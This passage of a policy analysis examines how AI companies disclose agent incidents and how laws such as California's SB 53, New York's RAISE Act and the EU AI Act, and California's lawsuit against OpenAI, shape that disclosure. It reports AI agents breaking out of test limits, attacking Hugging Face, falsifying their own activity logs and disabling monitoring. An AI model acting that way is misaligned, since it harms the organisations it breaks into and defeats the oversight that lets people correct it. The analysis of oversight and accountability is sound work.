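| OpenAI, weakened monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October | OpenAI's new reporting framework |

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. Its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests, and the company disclosed this before any newspaper reported it. The announcement came three months or more after the first break-in, but the delay alone is not evidence of concealment, because Anthropic may not have noticed the break-in sooner. But the announcement also came nine days after OpenAI's, which probably led Anthropic to search its records or made it less willing to withhold what it found.

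A shared supplier may have added to the pressure. IT Pro ran a headline blaming "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular for incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several companies use the same firm, each has to expect that an investigation into one will lead to the others. Sharing a firm therefore makes discovery more likely without any new law, but only for incidents that involve that firm.

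Google confirmed its May incident about four months later, after the press had reported it. Confirmation at that stage settles doubts, but it hardly counts as voluntary disclosure. The delay would be easier to defend if Google had learned of the incident only shortly before the press report.

In the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, OpenAI took between ten days and six weeks to tell the government, depending on when in August it found out. Some delay is reasonable, because a company needs to work out what its agents did before it alarms anyone. But the owner of a system cannot look for damage or change its passwords until it is told. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the stolen credentials, so it was able to act faster.

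The table also leaves out incidents that no company has disclosed and no outsider has found, and those could have the longest delays. There may be many of them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, far more than have been publicly named.

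Some companies disclosed incidents voluntarily before that summer, but how much they disclosed varied greatly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that METR found in public documents, 21 of them in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic had described more cases in enough detail to count, so the difference does not show that its agents misbehaved more often. According to The Decoder, METR urged companies after the attack on Hugging Face to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

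### Watched or alarmed?

OpenAI might have done all this even if the public had never heard about the incident. Its own agents had gained full control of one of its research clusters, which would worry any company. According to Mowshowitz, Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that training had slowed because unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz thinks this may have been the main reason.

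OpenAI has also slowed down without a scandal. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* praises the company for pausing an internal deployment to build new safeguards and then giving its own account of the problem. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had other agents try to escape and repaired the flaws they found. This event was milder than the attack on Hugging Face and still led to a pause, but OpenAI was by then under far more scrutiny than it had been in June.

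In May, June and early July, OpenAI's staff saw agents escape their limits, and the company kept testing. After a later incident became public, it paused training and spent heavily on monitoring. The contrast suggests that public scrutiny made a difference, but the later incident was also much worse, which could explain the stronger response. The leaders who resumed the tests on 7 July had also not grasped what the message board meant, so their decision does not show how they would have acted in private if they had understood the danger.

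An alarmed company has reason to repair its systems even if no one outside is watching, because it suffers if they fail again. Without outside pressure, it has much less reason to publish a list of its agents' misdeeds or to admit that an on-call team let a dangerous test continue. Alarm is enough to explain most of the pauses and security work, while outside pressure better explains the reporting framework and much of what OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI itself has connected its later agreements with outside assessors to a commitment it made under a White House accord.

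Publishing also helped OpenAI defend its conduct. When California sued the company in November, while the Federal Trade Commission was also looking into AI companies, a spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and the new framework (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). A company that expects to defend itself in court has a reason to build a record of openness, whatever its managers think of the danger.

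Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI did not become more cautious in every respect. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports, states that in August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups. Moving the work need not weaken it, but critics worried that it would. OpenAI made the change while under intense public scrutiny.

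Outsiders also helped OpenAI by giving it information. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned its own systems, and the company learned that its agents were tied to the break-in by comparing its findings with what Hugging Face knew. If Hugging Face had kept quiet about the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to see that the problem went beyond a damaged research cluster. Outsiders can help in this way without any threat of punishment, as long as the victim investigates and is willing to share the results.

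## Disclosure laws, their enforcement and lawsuits over public statements

OpenAI can drop its voluntary framework for reporting misbehaviour at any time. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have made some kinds of disclosure compulsory. A law can compel disclosure from companies that ignore scorecards and bad publicity, but only if officials can detect violations and are willing to act on them.

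### What SB 53 requires

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill. According to Mission Local, the earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch, and SB 53 left both out. The new law took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties fall on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires those large developers to provide five kinds of information:

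| What the company must provide | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly; changes published within 30 days, with a justification |
| A report on each new or substantially modified model | The public | By the time of release |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
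| A report of any "critical safety incident" | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| A warning of any such incident that threatens imminent death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased models from theft, but the law does not set a standard for any of them. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called this a "light-touch" approach. A company that wrote that it consults outside testers "where appropriate" would probably still comply if it consulted none.

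A large developer would be in more trouble if it promised outside testers four weeks and gave them none, because the law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. This made once-voluntary promises enforceable, but a company can still weaken a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification. The law does not require a list of every change, so it only partly addresses the unannounced revisions that Zhu counted.

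SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

The protection for whistleblowers is strong but narrow. A company may not punish a covered employee for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, the new rules do not protect reports to journalists, and they cover only employees whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely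 on California's general whistleblower law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. The company in the earlier example, which saved $20 million by skipping two weeks of tests, would profit even if it were certain to pay one fine. Fines alone would change its decision only if it expected to be fined for more than 20 violations. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so two weeks of skipped tests might be one violation or fourteen.

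The public also sees less than officials do. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send legislators and the governor a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. These limits protect companies' secrets and keep useful information from attackers, but customers and journalists may learn how many incidents there were without learning which companies to question.

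### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU's AI Act relies more on regulators and less on the public. A developer whose general-purpose model could pose risks across the EU must test it, reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Most of the resulting documents go to the European Commission's AI Office or to businesses that build on the model, but every developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data.

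New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies less time to report an incident.

| Law | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
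| EU, AI Act | "Without undue delay"; between 2 and 15 days for companies that follow the EU's code of practice | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $600 million, large enough to change the result of the deterrence inequality. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information. But its enforcement powers are so new that companies have had little chance to learn whether it will use them.

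Illinois has gone furthest on verification. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) describes the state's Senate Bill 315 as the first law in the country to require outside safety auditors. The requirement begins in 2028. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that the value of these audits will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

### A disclosure law that few employers seemed to follow

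These laws are all too new for a good study of compliance. The best-studied law on disclosure about algorithms is New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

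The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.7. In American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to fix anything, and relies instead on publication of the results to put pressure on the employer.

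For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audits, published by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The researchers could not show that any of the other employers had broken the law, because it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may have no such software, may have decided that its software doesn't count, or may be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". It also prevents unravelling, because applicants can't treat silence as bad news when so many employers might have nothing to disclose.

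Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, or employers that received bad results may have left them unpublished because they decided the law did not apply to their software or stopped using it.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. The city's consumer protection department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Operators at the city's helpline sent three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the wrong place.

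Complaints were a poor way to find violations because rejected applicants rarely know that software was involved. Users of frontier AI are also unlikely to notice when a developer skips a test. SB 53 has a clear advantage over the hiring law because it uses computing power and revenue to determine which companies it covers. There are so few frontier developers that an official could check in an afternoon whether each had published a framework, but checking whether a company has followed its framework or reported every incident is much harder.

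### The first year of SB 53

Companies could meet many of SB 53's public duties with documents they already produced, since the law accepts a system card as the report on a new model. It is less clear whether they are making the confidential filings the law also requires. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because she is one of the law's overseers, her uncertainty is evidence that the confidential filings give little reassurance to anyone outside the agencies.

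At the same hearing, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a compulsory report. The law defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
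- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale, so the first three categories don't apply.

The fourth is less clear. Mission Local reports that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. The law excludes deception during a test only if the test was "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the attack qualified, if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's office evidently read the law differently, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to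 cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

A disclosure law has a serious gap if it does not cover an attack by 700 agents on another company. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. His claim is hard to test, but the bill's compulsory audits would at least have given an outsider a reason to examine OpenAI's procedures before July.

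Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that after the attack, even OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and testing, to catch behaviour that could break through another organisation's security. This would close a second gap in the law, because the 15 days begin when a company discovers an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents may never have to report one.

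Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to carry out SB 53, also want the state to receive enough information about serious incidents. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later rules, and credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. They describe it as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. This overstates the government's role in verification, because SB 53 gives no official the power to test a model or order an audit. Verification depends on whistleblowers, outside researchers and the attorney general's ordinary powers of investigation.

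### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53's requirement that companies follow their frameworks came a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the safeguards were not required because its substitute tests and its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no sign that the model could work alone for long periods.

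The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not be sure, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The second argument is stronger, because a duty to keep a promise has little force if the company can decide what the promise means after it has acted. SB 53's good-faith exception may not help OpenAI either, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow a framework.

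However, a finding against OpenAI could have discouraged companies from rating their models cautiously. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* says the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity and was treating it as High out of caution. That classification triggered the disputed safeguards. If caution exposes a company to a fine, other companies may wait for definitive evidence before giving a model the higher rating.

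The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, there seems to have been no penalty or public finding. Other companies therefore cannot tell whether the state investigated the complaint and rejected it, is still investigating, or never started. Silence protects a company that may have done nothing wrong, but it also means the case can't change anyone's estimate of how likely a penalty is.

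The Midas Project raised the matter again after the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models reportedly worked alone for days. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* reports that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, asked where the safeguards were now. Several experts went further, arguing that the models had reached the framework's "Critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading supported them but could be disputed. The threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the agents exploited may not have been severe enough.

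Companies can reduce their legal risk by promising less in the enforceable document. Anthropic, for example, keeps its commitments under SB 53 separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. The ban on misleading statements may still apply to the voluntary policy if Anthropic publicly claims to follow it but does not.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, mainly under laws much older than SB 53. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

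The first claim is that OpenAI competed unfairly, which in California includes misleading the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI said that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, with robust monitoring and secure sandboxes. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards, broke its internal policies, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI's technical report will probably help the state on one point, because OpenAI acknowledges there that it had not used its monitoring software on the tests that went wrong. The court would still have to decide what the earlier assurances covered and whether they were misleading.

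The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or threatens many people. The state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. This claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said, so if it succeeded, a company could be liable for dangerous testing even if it had never published anything about safety.

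The complaint cites OpenAI's own report to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor, but the state says it can't tell because OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about all of them. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates a subpoena to September, and IBTimes UK dates one to October. Both may be right, since the complaint mentions more than one.

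OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to share information. OpenAI also objects that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. This objection has some merit as a matter of fairness, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, but it does not answer the claim that OpenAI misled people, which depends on what OpenAI said and did.

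The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. A misleading web page could count as one violation, which would make the penalty trivial, or as one for every Californian who read it, in which case 400 readers would be enough to reach $1 million. An old law against deception can therefore carry a heavier penalty than SB 53, which was written for AI. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at only $1,250 per violation.

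### Other states and the federal government

Florida sued an AI company over its public statements before California did. It sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally on 1 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance among the claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. By November at least eight states were suing over ChatGPT's alleged effects on children and vulnerable adults.

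After the attack, a coalition of state attorneys general also demanded information from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that the coalition thought the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Every state already has such laws, so officials do not need to wait for legislators to pass something like SB 53.

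The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar national ban on deceptive business practices. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first act of deception. It typically obtains an order forbidding the conduct and seeks fines if the company breaks it, so the immediate threat is smaller than the agency's size suggests.

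The White House chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that advertises its compliance but does not comply could face a deception claim, which might give the accord some indirect legal force.

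Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and narrower proposals continue to appear. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). SB 53 already covers part of this through its summaries of internal risk, but companies send those only to California.

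### More truthful, or quieter?

A deception claim penalizes a company for saying one thing and doing another. Suppose Aster's website says, "We monitor every test at all times," but Aster monitors only half of them. After California sues a competitor, Aster's lawyers notice the sentence. Aster could change its conduct and start monitoring every test. It could correct the sentence to "We monitor half of our tests," which would be embarrassing but useful to outsiders. Or it could write, "We use monitoring where appropriate." The vague wording is the easiest and safest option for Aster, but it leaves the public knowing less than an honest correction would.

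Research on lawsuits by investors suggests that many companies disclose less after being sued. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, studied 827 American cases filed between 1996 and 2005 over what companies had told their shareholders, and found that the companies gave investors less information after the lawsuits than before. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because much of what those companies cut back was voluntary, and the study covered the companies that were sued rather than competitors that saw it happen. Still, the finding makes it hard to assume that lawsuits make companies more candid.

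The best argument for having both disclosure laws and bans on deception is that SB 53 makes a large developer publish a framework and report on each new model, while the ban on deception gives it a reason to make those documents accurate. The documents can still be vague. To prevent that, a law would have to specify what companies must report, such as the share of tests they monitored, just as the hiring law specifies bias ratios.

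The California suit also creates a problem for companies that are honest about their failures, because they can be penalised for it in court as well as in the press. The Associated Press reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that agents had disabled some of its monitoring, and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. OpenAI published both voluntarily. The attorney general could hardly ignore them, and making an admission a complete defence would achieve nothing. But a general counsel at another company may decide it is safer not to publish such a paper, or not to count how often agents escape.

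A court or regulator could reduce this danger by setting lower penalties for incidents that a company reported promptly than for those it hid. SB 53 allows this because the size of a fine depends on the severity of the violation, but it does not guarantee a reduction for reporting. The effect of the OpenAI case on other companies may depend largely on which part of the state's argument succeeds. If OpenAI loses mainly because it admitted to more than 80 incidents, other companies will have a reason to stop counting theirs. They will have a reason to keep better records and hand them over if OpenAI loses because it told the public that its tests were under control and then withheld the details from investigators.
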